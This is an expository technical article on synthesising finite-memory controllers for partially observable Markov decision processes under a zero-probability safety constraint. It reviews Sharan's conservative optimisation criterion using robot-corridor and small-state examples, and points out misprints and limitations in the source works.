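# Maximising reward under a zero-probability safety constraint in partially observable control

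## Background: hidden states, finite-memory controllers and long-run behaviour

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models decision-making with incomplete information. The world is always in one of a fixed set of states, but the controller cannot observe the state directly. At each step, the controller receives a noisy observation and picks an action, and the world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Some states carry reward, and the usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

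A stricter version of the problem requires the controller to keep the long-run probability of entering certain forbidden states at exactly zero. Sharan (2014), in *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis in Partially Observed Environments*, worked on this version with robots in mind. One of her examples is a two-armed robot that has to take a wheel off its hub, where neither the cameras nor the force sensors can detect with certainty whether a nut has come off. Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, gave a shorter and tidier account of the same method. Both works replace the original problem with a stricter "conservative" one that is easier to compute with. Understanding how they do this requires a few ideas about hidden states, controllers with limited memory, and what a random process does if it runs forever.

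### A robot in a corridor

Sharan's running example is a corridor drawn as a grid with seven columns and N rows. The cell in column x and row y has the number x + 7y, with both counts starting from 0, so cells 0 to 6 form the bottom row and cells 7 to 13 the row above it. A wheeled robot starts in cell 1, and its goal is cell 6, in the bottom right corner. Cell 3, in the middle of the bottom row, is a stairwell that the robot should avoid.

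The robot can move right, left, up or down, or stop. Stopping always works. Away from the walls, a move to the right takes the robot to the next cell with probability 0.8, and it slips diagonally into the row above or the row below with probability 0.1 each. Cell 9 is diagonally above the stairwell, which is cell 3, so a robot that moves right from cell 9 ends up in the stairwell one time in ten. The other moves slip in the same way.

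The sensor reports a cell number. Away from the walls, the report is correct with probability 0.6 and names each of the eight neighbouring cells with probability 0.05. The robot knows where it started, but after a few slips and wrong readings it no longer knows which row it is in, and whether a move to the right is safe depends on the row. With two rows, the robot cannot get past the stairwell safely, because on every route into the cell above the stairwell it can slip into the stairwell. With three or more rows, it can pass safely provided that it starts its crossing high enough.

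T(s′|s,α) is the probability that action α takes the world from state s to state s′, and O(o|s) is the probability of observation o in state s. A starting distribution gives the probability that each state is the first. In the corridor, it assigns probability 1 to cell 1.

### Beliefs and rewards

A controller could in principle store every action and observation so far. With four rows there are 28 possible readings and five actions, hence 140 combinations per step, and after ten steps the number of possible histories exceeds 10²¹. Fortunately one can compress the history without losing anything relevant. The belief b is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything that has happened, and Bayes' rule updates it after each action α and observation o:

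b′(s′) = O(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s,α) b(s) / c

The sum applies the motion model to the old belief, the factor O(o|s′) weights each state by the probability of the new reading in that state, and c is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot in the four-row corridor is equally likely to be in cell 9 or in cell 16, directly above it. The sensor reads 16. Cell 16 produces that reading with probability 0.6 and cell 9 with probability 0.05, so the belief shifts to about 0.92 for cell 16 and 0.08 for cell 9. Moving right would now take the robot into the stairwell with probability about 0.008, since it can slip in only from cell 9. If the robot stops and reads 16 again, the risk falls below 0.001. More readings of 16 lower it further, but never to zero. A reading of 23 would make the risk zero, because cell 23 borders cell 16 but lies two rows above cell 9, so the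 robot cannot be in cell 9. Whether a move meets a requirement of exactly zero risk therefore depends on which states still have positive probability (the belief support), not on how large those probabilities are.

Reward enters through a function r(s) of the state. The standard measure is the expected discounted sum,

η = E[ r(s₀) + β r(s₁) + β² r(s₂) + … ], with 0 < β < 1,

which makes early reward worth more than late reward. If cell 6 pays 1 per step and β = 0.9, a robot that arrives at step 10 and stays there collects about 3.5, and one that arrives at step 20 collects about 1.2. The main alternative is the long-run average reward per step. It ignores the delay completely, as both robots end up with an average of 1. Discounting rewards haste, while the average describes where the system finally settles, and the zero constraint will need that second kind of information.

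### Controllers with finite memory

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory states, called nodes here and "I-states" in the sources. When it is in node g and receives observation o, it moves to node g′ and issues action α with probability ω(g′,α|g,o). A separate distribution gives the probability of starting in each node. A controller is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

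Once such a controller runs the POMDP, no open choices remain. The pair [s,g] of world state and node is enough to give the odds for the next pair:

Pr([s′,g′] | [s,g]) = Σₒ Σ_α O(o|s) · ω(g′,α|g,o) · T(s′|s,α)

From left to right, the sensor produces o, the controller responds with a node and an action, and the world changes state. The result is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. We call this the closed-loop chain ("global Markov chain" in the sources). With 28 cells and three nodes, it has 84 states. The corresponding chain for a controller that uses its whole history has infinitely many states.

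A small calculation shows how the formula works. In the corridor with four rows, let a controller with a single node move right whenever the reading lies in row 2 or row 3, and up otherwise. Suppose that the robot is in cell 9, which is in row 1. Three of the neighbouring cells lie in row 2, so the controller moves right with probability 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, and the move slips into the stairwell with probability 0.1. The closed-loop chain therefore jumps from cell 9 to cell 3 with probability 0.015. Now change the rule so that only readings in row 3 trigger a move to the right. Cell 9 never produces such a reading, and the jump has probability zero. (This rule gets the robot across. It would need more nodes to bring it down to cell 6 afterwards.)

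This trick fails with three rows. Cell 9 is now in the middle row, its readings spread over all three rows, and any reading the robot can get in the top row it can also get in cell 9. No single observation guarantees a safe crossing, so the controller needs memory. In a variant of the corridor where up and down moves never slip, the robot can cross safely by starting in the top row and moving up after every move to the right, because each crossing move then begins in the top row and drops the robot by at most one row. Sharan's heuristic for finding a first safe controller evaluated each choice using only the latest observation. In that variant, it succeeded with four rows but failed with three, although safe controllers exist in that case.

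### Transient states, recurrent classes and absorption

Like every finite Markov chain, the closed-loop chain has one or more recurrent classes. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain can never leave once it enters, and within which it can get from any state to any other. All other states are transient, which means the chain visits them a finite number of times on average and then never again. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a recurrent class, which is called absorption, and then visits every state in that class infinitely often.

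Here is a crude version of the corridor with four states.

| From | to Left | to Above | to Stairs | to Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Above | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Stairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Stairs and Goal are recurrent classes of one state each, and Left and Above are transient. Let x be the probability of ending in Stairs from Left, and y the same from Above. One step of the chain gives x = 0.5x + 0.5y and y = 0.2x + 0.1. The first equation gives x = y, and substituting this into the second gives x = y = 0.125. The robot reaches Goal with the remaining probability, 0.875.

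For larger chains, the same calculation uses a matrix. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are expected numbers of visits. Starting from Left, the chain spends an average of 2.5 steps in Left and 1.25 steps in Above. Each step in Above leads to Stairs with probability 0.1, so the probability of reaching Stairs is 1.25 × 0.1 = 0.125, as before.

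If the robot can climb out, so that Stairs leads back to Left with probability 1, then Stairs becomes transient and Goal is the only recurrent class. The robot reaches Goal with probability 1, but it still falls down the stairs at least once with probability 0.125. A condition on long-run behaviour alone permits such a fall, so it matters a good deal whether the problem defines "avoid" as never entering Stairs or only as not visiting it in the long run.

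Reducing the dangerous 0.1 in the table to 0.001, and giving the difference to Goal, lowers the probability of ending in Stairs to 0.00125, but Stairs is still reachable. Only deleting the transition brings the probability to zero. Sharan distinguishes a controller's structure from its quality. The structure is the number of nodes and the set of choices with positive probability (the controller support). For a given model, structure alone determines which states are transient and which are recurrent. The quality is the sizes of the probabilities, which determine only how likely each recurrent class is. A requirement of exactly zero is therefore a requirement on structure. Because structure changes in discrete steps, optimisation methods that adjust numbers smoothly are poorly suited to this requirement.

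### From a task to repeat and avoid states

Real tasks are usually more complex than "reach this cell", so Sharan writes them in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. She writes the corridor task as "eventually always in cell 6, and always not in cell 3". A patrol task would use "always eventually", which means "again and again, forever".

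Standard software translates any such formula into a Rabin automaton, a small finite machine that changes its state at every step according to the facts that hold at that step. The automaton has one or more pairs of state sets. To succeed, it must enter the first set only finitely often and the second set infinitely often for at least one pair (Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, 2012, *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*). We call states in the first set avoid states and those in the second repeat states.

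The corridor needs only three automaton states: waiting, home and failed. Until the robot enters cell 3, the stairwell, the automaton is in home when the robot is in cell 6 and in waiting when it is elsewhere. Once the robot enters cell 3, the automaton moves to failed and stays there. The repeat set is {home} and the avoid set is {waiting, failed}. An avoid state need not represent a dangerous place. The automaton may spend a thousand steps in waiting, as long as it eventually leaves for good. But a single visit to the stairwell violates the condition, because the automaton can never leave failed. The ban on entering the stairwell thus becomes a condition on long-run behaviour.

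The last step joins the automaton to the POMDP. A state of the product model is a pair ⟨s,q⟩ of world state and automaton state, and its transitions are

T(⟨s′,q′⟩ | ⟨s,q⟩, α) = T(s′|s,α) if the facts true in s′ take the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

This rule comes from Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, who used it in a fully observed setting. Sharan instead uses the facts true in the old state s, which counts the first state twice but is harmless in this task. A product state is an avoid or repeat state if its automaton component is one. The observations still depend only on the cell, so the automaton state is hidden too, and the robot may have rolled through cell 3 without being able to tell.

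With four rows, the product has 28 × 3 = 84 states, and a three-node controller gives a chain of 252 states. The number of states can grow much faster, because translating a formula into an automaton is doubly exponential in the worst case. Ahmadi and colleagues point out, however, that useful parts of the language translate in polynomial time.

A recurrent class of the closed-loop chain is good if, for some pair, it contains a repeat state and no avoid state. Once the chain enters a recurrent class, it visits every state in that class infinitely often, so the task succeeds with probability 1 if the class is good and fails with probability 1 otherwise. The probability that the task succeeds is therefore the probability of absorption into a good class, calculated as in the four-state example.

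### Why settle for finite memory

The best controller may need more memory than any finite-state controller has. Suppose a robot must pass a dangerous gate infinitely many times. Before each pass it can take any number of readings, and each one tends to lower the chance of a mistake, but no reading ever rules one out. A controller with unlimited memory can keep taking readings until the risk is below 1/100 for the first pass, 1/200 for the second, 1/400 for the third, and so on. The risks add up to at most 1/50, so it has at least a 98 per cent chance of never failing. A finite-state controller cannot keep lowering the risk in this way. Its closed-loop chain is finite, so the risk per pass stays above some fixed positive number, and over infinitely many passes it fails with probability 1.

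Central questions about policies with unlimited memory are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999 for the question of whether a POMDP with no time limit has a policy that earns at least a given amount. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports the result for both discounted and average reward. For average reward, the proof encodes a Turing machine, so that deciding whether such a policy exists would decide whether the machine halts. This proof works even for POMDPs that give no observations.

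This is less of a problem for discounted reward. If the reward is at most 1 per step and β = 0.9, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total, so one can cut the problem off there and solve only the first 100 steps. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) lists even near-optimal discounted control as undecidable, which cannot be right given this argument. In practice, methods that work on a sample of the reachable beliefs solve moderately large discounted problems to any desired precision, as *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) notes.

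No such cut-off exists for questions about the long run. The problem of reaching a goal with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes. So is the problem of finding the policy with the best chance of satisfying a temporal-logic formula, according to Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, studied the yes-or-no question of whether some controller succeeds with probability 1. They considered parity objectives, a standard form into which one can translate every temporal-logic task. With unrestricted memory, the question is undecidable even for very special cases, and so is the question of whether some controller succeeds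 with positive probability.

Restricting the controller to finite memory changes the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that both questions then become decidable and are EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm exists but needs exponential time in the worst case. The controller may also need a number of nodes exponential in the size of the model. (Both Sharan and Ahmadi and colleagues attach the EXPTIME result for parity objectives to unbounded memory, where it does not hold.)

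The problem remains hard even for controllers with no memory, which assign an action to each observation. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that deciding whether such a controller can earn a given reward over an infinite horizon is NP-complete, for both discounted and average reward, and that an efficient algorithm can approximate the best achievable value only if P = NP. The title of *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) states a similar result for using small-memory policies to bring the probability of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1. A method that must run in reasonable time will therefore generally miss the best controller of a given size. Sharan's method starts from a small controller that already meets the constraint, improves one node at a time, and adds nodes when it can find no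 further improvement, without guaranteeing that it finds the best controller.

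## How the problem is posed

The controller should visit repeat states early and often, and it should keep out of avoid states. A simple reward is enough to express the first goal. The second needs a more careful definition, because "avoid" can mean several things for a system that runs forever.

### What "avoid" can mean

In the strictest reading, the system never enters an avoid state. This suits a stairwell, and Sharan gives the example "Never be close to a staircase."

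The Rabin automaton uses a weaker reading, in which the system may enter avoid states only a finite number of times. Because the closed-loop chain is finite, this holds with probability 1 exactly when the chain cannot end up in a recurrent class that contains an avoid state. The corridor task needs both readings, and the automaton represents the ban on the stairwell with the state "failed", which it can never leave.

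An intermediate reading allows the system to enter avoid states while the controller is still getting into position, but never after it has settled. Sharan builds this reading into her optimisation problem, and most of the work is in defining "settled" for a controller that cannot observe the state.

For example, in the four-state corridor where the robot can climb out of the stairwell, a fall on the way to Goal violates a complete ban on Stairs but is allowed under the other two readings.

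A complete ban can leave no useful controller. Sharan illustrates this with a model that has five states and two actions, α1 and α2. The system starts in s1, s5 is the only repeat state, and s3 is the only avoid state. One set of moves that behaves as she describes is this:

| State | Next state under α1 | Next state under α2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (start) | s2 | s1 |
| s2 | s3 | s2 |
| s3 (avoid) | s5 | s5 |
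| s4 | s3 | s5 |
| s5 (repeat) | s4 | s5 |

Suppose also that the sensor always gives the same reading, so the controller must rely on memory. If the controller issues α1 twice and α2 from then on, the system passes through s1, s2 and s3 and then stays in s5. It enters the avoid state, s3, once and satisfies the task with probability 1. But every route from s1 to s5 leads through s3, so under a complete ban on entering s3 the controller could never issue α1 in s2, and the system would never reach s5.

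### Turning a risk into an average

Sharan begins with a convenient way to compute the long-run risk, which is the probability of ever entering an avoid state. She later applies this calculation only to the part of the run after the controller has settled.

The first step is to change the model so that the system can never leave an avoid state:

T_mod(s′|s,α) = 1 if s is an avoid state and s′ = s

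T_mod(s′|s,α) = 0 if s is an avoid state and s′ ≠ s

T_mod(s′|s,α) = T(s′|s,α) if s is not an avoid state

The controller can still move from node to node, but the system's state no longer changes. The second step is to assign a reward r_av(s) of 1 to every time step spent in an avoid state and 0 to every other time step. By the lemma, the long-run average of this reward in the modified chain equals the long-run risk in the original chain.

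The proof takes four steps.

1. Sort the runs that enter an avoid state by the step k at which they first do so. No run belongs to two values of k, so the long-run risk is the sum of the probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Take any path that first enters an avoid state at step k. Its probability is the probability of its starting point times the probabilities of its k transitions. All of these transitions start outside the avoid states, where the two models agree. The path therefore has the same probability in both chains, and so does the sum over all such paths.
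3. In the modified chain, such a path earns nothing before step k and 1 at every step from k onwards. Its average over the first n steps is (n − k)/n, which tends to 1 as n grows. A path that never enters an avoid state has an average of 0.
4. The expected long-run average is therefore 1 times the probability of entering an avoid state plus 0 times the probability of staying out, which is the long-run risk. (The averages always lie between 0 and 1, so it makes no difference whether one takes the expectation before or after letting n grow.)

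The four-state corridor shows why the modification matters. When the robot can climb out of Stairs, it spends an expected total of only 1/7 of a step there, so the long-run average fraction of time in Stairs is zero even though it may fall and recover. If Stairs is made absorbing, the average rises to 0.125, the probability of falling at least once.

A long-run average is useful because it satisfies a set of linear equations, the Poisson equation, which an optimiser can use as constraints. The lemma also holds for any starting distribution, which matters because the calculation has to start from a later point in the run than the true starting point. In the five-state model, the successful controller enters s3 with probability 1, so its average from s1 is 1, and requiring that average to be zero would bring back the complete ban.

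### Two groups of nodes

A run can naturally be called settled once the closed-loop chain enters a recurrent class. The controller receives only observations, so it cannot reliably detect when this happens. Sharan notes that one can at best sum the belief over the recurrent states, which gives the probability that the run has settled. She therefore imagines an oracle that signals the end of the transient period, and then looks for something in the controller that could stand in for it.

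Her substitute is a division of the controller's memory. Before the optimisation starts, the designer sorts the nodes into transient nodes, G_tr, and steady-state nodes, G_ss, and forbids any return from the second group to the first:

ω(g′,α|g,o) = 0 whenever g is in G_ss and g′ is in G_tr, for every action α and observation o.

A run can thus switch groups at most once. It may never switch, and it may also begin in a steady-state node. In one case study by Ahmadi and colleagues, the best starting node after the first few improvements was a steady-state node, so the controller stopped using its transient nodes.

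The names alone mean little, because the controller switches nodes according to its memory, its observations and chance, and can enter a steady-state node long before the chain reaches a recurrent class. Sharan makes the division meaningful by tying both the reward and the safety condition to it. A visit to a repeat state earns a reward only if the controller is in a steady-state node at the time. After such a visit, the probability of ever entering an avoid state must be zero.

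A run counts as settled once it has visited a repeat state while the controller is in a steady-state node. Switching to a steady-state node is not enough, so a run may still enter an avoid state there if it has not yet visited a repeat state in such a node.

### The modified chain and its starting points

To express this condition as an average, Sharan defines a second version of the closed-loop chain, in which avoid states are absorbing only while the controller is in a steady-state node. Its transition probabilities T_ssd([s′,g′] | [s,g]) are

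Σₒ Σ_α O(o|s) · ω(g′,α|g,o) · T(s′|s,α) if g is a transient node,

Σₒ Σ_α O(o|s) · ω(g′,α|g,o) · T_mod(s′|s,α) if g and g′ are both steady-state nodes,

0 if g is a steady-state node and g′ is a transient node.

The sources call this the "steady state detecting" chain. It is used only for the calculation and detects nothing while the robot is running. The real system follows the ordinary closed-loop chain, in which avoid states need not be absorbing.

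Both the thesis and the 2020 paper give the first formula only for moves from a transient node to a steady-state node, and neither gives a formula for moves between two transient nodes. This must be an oversight. If the chain moves from a transient node to a steady-state node with probability 0.1, the remaining 0.9 must be assigned to other moves, and both texts state that the system may visit avoid states during the transient phase. It is natural to use the ordinary transitions for moves between transient nodes. This choice does not affect the safety constraint, because the constraint applies to a chain that starts in steady-state nodes and never leaves them.

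The starting distribution for the constraint is uniform over all pairs of a repeat state and a steady-state node:

ι_ss([s,g]) = 1 / (number of steady-state nodes × number of repeat states) if s is a repeat state and g is a steady-state node, and 0 otherwise.

Combining each of the two repeat states with each of the three steady-state nodes gives six pairs, each with probability 1/6. By the lemma, the long-run average from this distribution is the mean of the six pairs' long-run risks. None of these risks can be negative, so the mean is zero only if all six are zero. Any distribution that gives all six pairs positive probability would impose the same requirement.

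This covers pairs that the controller may never reach, which makes the condition stricter than the task requires. In the corridor, one has to remove impossible pairs before starting. The product model with four rows has 28 repeat states, because it combines each of the 28 cells with the automaton state "home". But the automaton can be in "home" only when the robot is in cell 6, so the other 27 combinations never occur. If they stayed in the model, the constraint would also apply to them, and no controller could satisfy it. Once they are removed, it is enough for every steady-state node to issue Stop after any reading that the sensor can give in cell 6.

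### The conservative criterion

All the parts are now in place. Two more reward functions are needed: r_rep(s) is 1 in repeat states and 0 elsewhere, and r_G(g) is 1 in steady-state nodes and 0 in transient nodes. κ(g) is the probability that the controller starts in node g. For a fixed number of nodes and a fixed division into two groups, Sharan's "conservative optimization criterion" is to choose ω and κ so as to

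maximise η_β = E[ Σₜ βᵗ · r_rep(sₜ) · r_G(gₜ) ]

subject to

(1) η_av = lim (1/n) · E_ssd[ Σₜ r_av(sₜ) · r_G(gₜ) ] = 0, where the sum runs over the first n steps and n goes to infinity,

(2) ω(g′,α|g,o) = 0 for g in G_ss and g′ in G_tr,

(3) Σ ω(g′,α|g,o) = 1 for every node g and observation o, where the sum runs over all g′ and α,

(4) ω(g′,α|g,o) ≥ 0,

(5) Σ κ(g) = 1 and κ(g) ≥ 0, where the sum runs over all nodes g.

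The objective is the expected number of visits to repeat states in steady-state nodes, with less weight on later visits. This expectation uses the ordinary closed-loop chain and the true starting distribution. Condition 1 is the zero constraint. Its expectation uses the modified chain and starts from ι_ss, so the objective and the constraint involve two different processes with the same controller. Condition 2 prevents a return to the transient nodes. The other conditions ensure that ω and κ are proper probabilities.

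Condition 4 corrects another error in both works, which print ω(g′,α|g,o) = 1 for all nodes, actions and observations. With two nodes and two actions, the controller's four choices would each have probability 1, giving a sum of 4 instead of 1. Both works give the correct form, ω ≥ 0, in their conditions for improving a single node. Condition 1 also needs a small correction, because the printed version has r instead of r_av. The next chapter of the thesis makes the intended meaning clear by defining the reward as the product of r_av and r_G.

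A task can have several pairs of avoid and repeat sets, but the criterion handles one pair at a time. For a task such as "settle in cell a or settle in cell b", one can solve a separate problem for each pair and keep the better controller. One could also replace the zero in condition 1 with a small positive number, which would allow the controller a small risk.

### A controller that fails and one that passes

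Sharan tests the construction on the five-state model with two small controllers. Both have one transient node, g1, where they start, and one steady-state node, g2. In g1 they always issue α1, and at each step they move to g2 with probability p or stay with probability 1 − p. They differ only in what they do in g2.

The failing controller continues with α1 in g2. Checking condition 1 means starting the modified chain in s5 with g2, the only pair that ι_ss allows. The action α1 takes the system to s4 and then to s3, where it stays. The long-run average is 1, so the controller violates the constraint. The real system would cycle through s3, s5 and s4 forever. It would visit both the repeat state and the avoid state infinitely often, so the task would fail with probability 1.

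The passing controller issues α2 in g2. Starting from s5 with g2, the system stays in s5 and the long-run average is 0. The controller never returns from g2 to g1, and its probabilities add up to 1, so it meets every condition. While the controller is in g1, the system may pass through s3 any number of times. The controller may also switch to g2 as the system enters s3, because the next step takes the system to s5, where it stays.

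How often does the passing controller succeed? If it switches at the first step, it arrives in g2 with the system in s2, and α2 keeps it there forever. This happens with probability p. If it switches later, the system ends up in s5. The task therefore succeeds with probability 1 − p, as long as p is greater than 0. (With p = 0, the controller never leaves g1, and the system goes round in circles.)

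The constraint is necessary because a failing controller can collect more reward than a passing one, even though the objective rewards the right states. With p = 1 and β = 0.9, the failing controller visits s5 in g2 at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on, and would collect a discounted reward of about 2.7. The passing controller with p = 0.01 collects 0.7, although it succeeds 99 times out of 100.

### What the objective measures

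The last comparison shows that discounted reward and the probability of satisfying the task are different quantities. They compare as follows for the passing controller with β = 0.9.

| p | Probability of success | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.58 |
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.41 |

A small p gives the best chance of success, but the controller spends a long time in g1 without earning reward. The reward is highest near p = 0.24, where the task fails about one time in four. A third node would resolve the conflict here, because a controller with two transient nodes can count to two and switch at the right moment. It then succeeds with probability 1 and collects a reward of 7.29.

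Sharan prefers the discounted reward for practical reasons. A robot may have to finish before its battery runs low, or cross a debris field quickly to reach an emergency. The probability of success also does not reflect how often the system visits repeat states once it has settled. Suppose a controller goes on to the repeat state with probability 1 − p on each round and takes a side loop with probability p. At p = 0.999, it still visits the repeat state infinitely often, but with about a thousand side loops between visits. Her earlier method, which maximises the probability of success directly, needs an extra term to prevent this, and she had to tune that term's settings by hand. Discounting makes early and frequent visits part of the objective.

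Discounting can lead to a higher risk of failure, even for a controller with plenty of memory. In one of Sharan's larger grids, the robot may settle in either of two goal cells but must stay out of certain forbidden cells. With her earlier method, the robot reached one goal with probability 0.974 and the other with probability 1, so the method chose the safe one. The riskier goal is the nearer one for a robot that can see where it is. With β = 0.9, each step of delay reduces the reward by 10 per cent, while the lower chance of success reduces the expected reward by only 2.6 per cent. If the risky route were one step shorter, a discounted objective would favour it.

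The zero constraint would not prevent this choice. It applies only from the first rewarded visit onwards, and a controller that stops at the nearer goal satisfies it. Condition 1 does not cover a robot that enters a forbidden cell on the way, or one that falls down the stairs before reaching cell 6, because neither has earned any reward yet. The "zero probability" guarantee in the conservative criterion therefore covers only the settled phase, and a designer who wants to rule out the stairwell from the first step has to add a separate constraint. The absorbing-state lemma can supply one, with "failed" as the only avoid state and the robot's true starting point as the start.

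Maximising reward can also fail tasks that require repeated visits. Suppose a robot has to visit cell b again and again. It can take a short cut that reaches b after one step but then leaves it stuck elsewhere forever, or a long route that reaches b after 25 steps and lets it stay there. With β = 0.9, the short cut earns 0.9 and the long route about 0.72, so the optimal controller takes the short cut and fails the task with probability 1. The zero-probability constraint does not prevent this because the task has no states to avoid.

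Sharan is aware that discounting gives little weight to late visits, but she argues that frequent early visits should continue because the controller follows the same rules at every step. This is reasonable in many models, but it can fail, as the short cut shows. She also describes her approach as "sound, but not complete" for maximising the probability of success. If "sound" means that the resulting controller has some chance of satisfying the task, the criterion alone does not ensure soundness.

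The corridor task does not have this problem. Every automaton state other than "home" is an avoid state, so after its first reward the robot must stay in cell 6 forever. The robot therefore succeeds in every run in which it earns a reward. If it arrives at step k, it earns βᵏ/(1 − β), and as β approaches 1, the expected reward multiplied by 1 − β approaches the probability that the robot reaches cell 6 and stays there. For tasks of this kind, the two objectives nearly agree when β is close to 1. For a patrol task, the limit also depends on how often the robot visits its targets, so the objectives still differ.

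### From the thesis to the 2020 paper

Sharan's thesis treats the two objectives separately. According to its abstract, one is the probability of satisfying the task, which she optimises by following gradients, and the other is visiting chosen states quickly and often. The conservative criterion belongs to the second. In her conclusion, she says that designing rewards from which one can compute the probability of success was an open problem as of 2014.

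Six years later, Ahmadi and colleagues reused the second approach almost unchanged. Their paper has the same two groups of nodes, modified chain and starting distribution, and the same misprints in the chain and the criterion. It leaves out the gradient method and the five-state example.

The paper also blurs the distinction between the objectives. According to the abstract, the controllers maximise the probability of satisfying the task, and the paper first states that problem formally, as maximising the probability of absorption into a good recurrent class. It then switches to the discounted reward, which is the objective the algorithm uses. The controller "value" reported to rise with each iteration is therefore the discounted reward. For the corridor, a separate curve shows the probability of reaching cell 6 within 20 steps.

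## What the conservative criterion rules out

Condition 1 tests every pair of a repeat state and a steady-state node, including pairs that the controller never reaches. A controller can therefore do its task perfectly and still fail the test. Sharan's thesis gives a small example.

### A perfect controller that fails

Her model has four states and two actions. States s2 and s3 are repeat states, and s4 is the only avoid state. These moves fit her description:

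| State | Next state under α1 | Next state under α2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (start) | s2 | s3 |
| s2 (repeat) | s2 | s4 |
| s3 (repeat) | s4 | s3 |
| s4 (avoid) | s4 | s4 |

Suppose again that the sensor always gives the same reading. The controller starts in a transient node, g1, issues α1 and moves to its only steady-state node, g2, where it issues α1 forever. The system goes from s1 to s2 and stays there, so the task succeeds with probability 1. With β = 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and no controller achieves a higher reward in this model.

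Condition 1 starts the modified chain from each repeat state combined with g2:

| Starting pair | Probability under ι_ss | Effect of α1 | Long-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| [s2, g2] | 1/2 | stays in s2 | 0 |
| [s3, g2] | 1/2 | moves to s4 | 1 |

The constraint value is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ instead of zero. The controller fails because of what it would do in s3, a state it never visits. Issuing α2 forever would also complete the task by settling in s3, but it fails because of what would happen in s2.

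Adding nodes to the controller does not help. Suppose the controller issues α1 with probability q when it starts in a given steady-state node. Its risk is then at least q from s3 and at least 1 − q from s2, so the mean of the two risks is at least ½. This holds for every steady-state node, so no controller of any size brings the constraint value below ½. The problem would still have no solution if the risk budget were 0.4 instead of zero.

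Counting only s2 as a repeat state solves the problem in this case. The task requires infinitely many visits to the repeat set as a whole, so a controller that keeps returning to s2 satisfies it whether or not s3 is in the set. With s3 excluded, the starting distribution contains only [s2, g2], and the α1 controller passes. In general, one can try different subsets of the repeat states, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional state.

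### Controllers that rely on memory

Shrinking the repeat set does not always work, because the condition also combines each repeat state with nodes that the controller never uses there. For example, a robot moves along a row of four cells, where the two inner cells are repeat states and the two outer cells are avoid states. It can only move left or right, its moves always succeed, and it has no useful sensor. It starts in the left inner cell and alternates between two steady-state nodes, moving right in one and left in the other, so it moves back and forth between the inner cells forever and never enters an outer one.

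Of the four pairs to test, the two that occur have risk 0. The other two have risk 1, because the robot would move right from the right inner cell or left from the left one. The constraint value is again ½. If only the left inner cell counted as a repeat state, the controller would have to move right from it in every steady-state node. Its second move would then also take the robot right, into the outer cell, so no controller could pass.

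The robot in this example knows where it is only because it remembers its last move. Condition 1 does not let a controller rely on such knowledge, since every steady-state node must be safe in every repeat state. The controller can therefore tell these states apart only by its observations. The criterion excludes little when the sensor can distinguish states that require different actions, but it can exclude much when the controller has to remember its position.

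The conservative criterion can delay the robot even in the corridor, where only cell 6 earns a reward. Suppose that Stop is the only action certain to keep the robot in cell 6. In every steady-state node, the controller must then issue Stop after any reading that cell 6 can produce (5, 6, 12 or 13). But a robot in the neighbouring cell 12 gets one of these readings with probability 0.6 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.75. If the controller switches to a steady-state node while the robot is still in cell 12, the robot stands still for three steps out of four on average until it leaves that cell.

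### Looser constraints

Sharan states that condition 1 is stronger than she needs. She wants to ensure that, on runs that can occur, no avoid state follows a visit to a repeat state in a steady-state node. Two simple alternatives outside her method come closer to this aim in some respects but fall short in others.

One is to keep the modified chain but start it where the real system starts. This true-start constraint is

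lim (1/n) · E_ssd[ Σₜ r_av(sₜ) · r_G(gₜ) ] = 0, from the real starting distribution and starting node.

By the same argument as in the absorbing-state lemma, the left side is the probability that the system is ever in an avoid state while the controller is in a steady-state node. State-node pairs that never occur no longer matter, so the perfect controllers in both examples above pass.

However, the constraint now also applies between the switch to a steady-state node and the first rewarded visit. In the five-state model from the previous section, every route to the repeat state s5 leads through the avoid state s3. The three-node controller that earns 7.29 enters its steady-state node just as the system enters s3. It passes the conservative criterion, but its true-start value is 1. Adding another transient node fixes this by delaying the switch one step, and the reward remains 7.29.

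Delay works here only because the controller can predict when the system leaves s3. Suppose instead that the system leaves s3 for s5 with probability ½ at each step and otherwise stays. After k steps it is still in s3 with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is never zero, so no controller can earn any reward under the true-start constraint. The conservative criterion still accepts a controller that succeeds with probability 1. The corridor poses a similar difficulty because the automaton state "waiting" is an avoid state. The controller would have to be certain that the robot was in cell 6 before switching, but no reading can confirm this because cell 12 can produce every reading that cell 6 can.

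The other alternative drops the modified chain and requires the long-run share of time in avoid states to be zero:

lim (1/n) · E[ Σₜ r_av(sₜ) ] = 0, in the ordinary closed-loop chain from the real start.

The long-run fraction of time spent in transient states is zero, so this frequency constraint is equivalent to requiring that the automaton's condition, "only finitely often", holds with probability 1.

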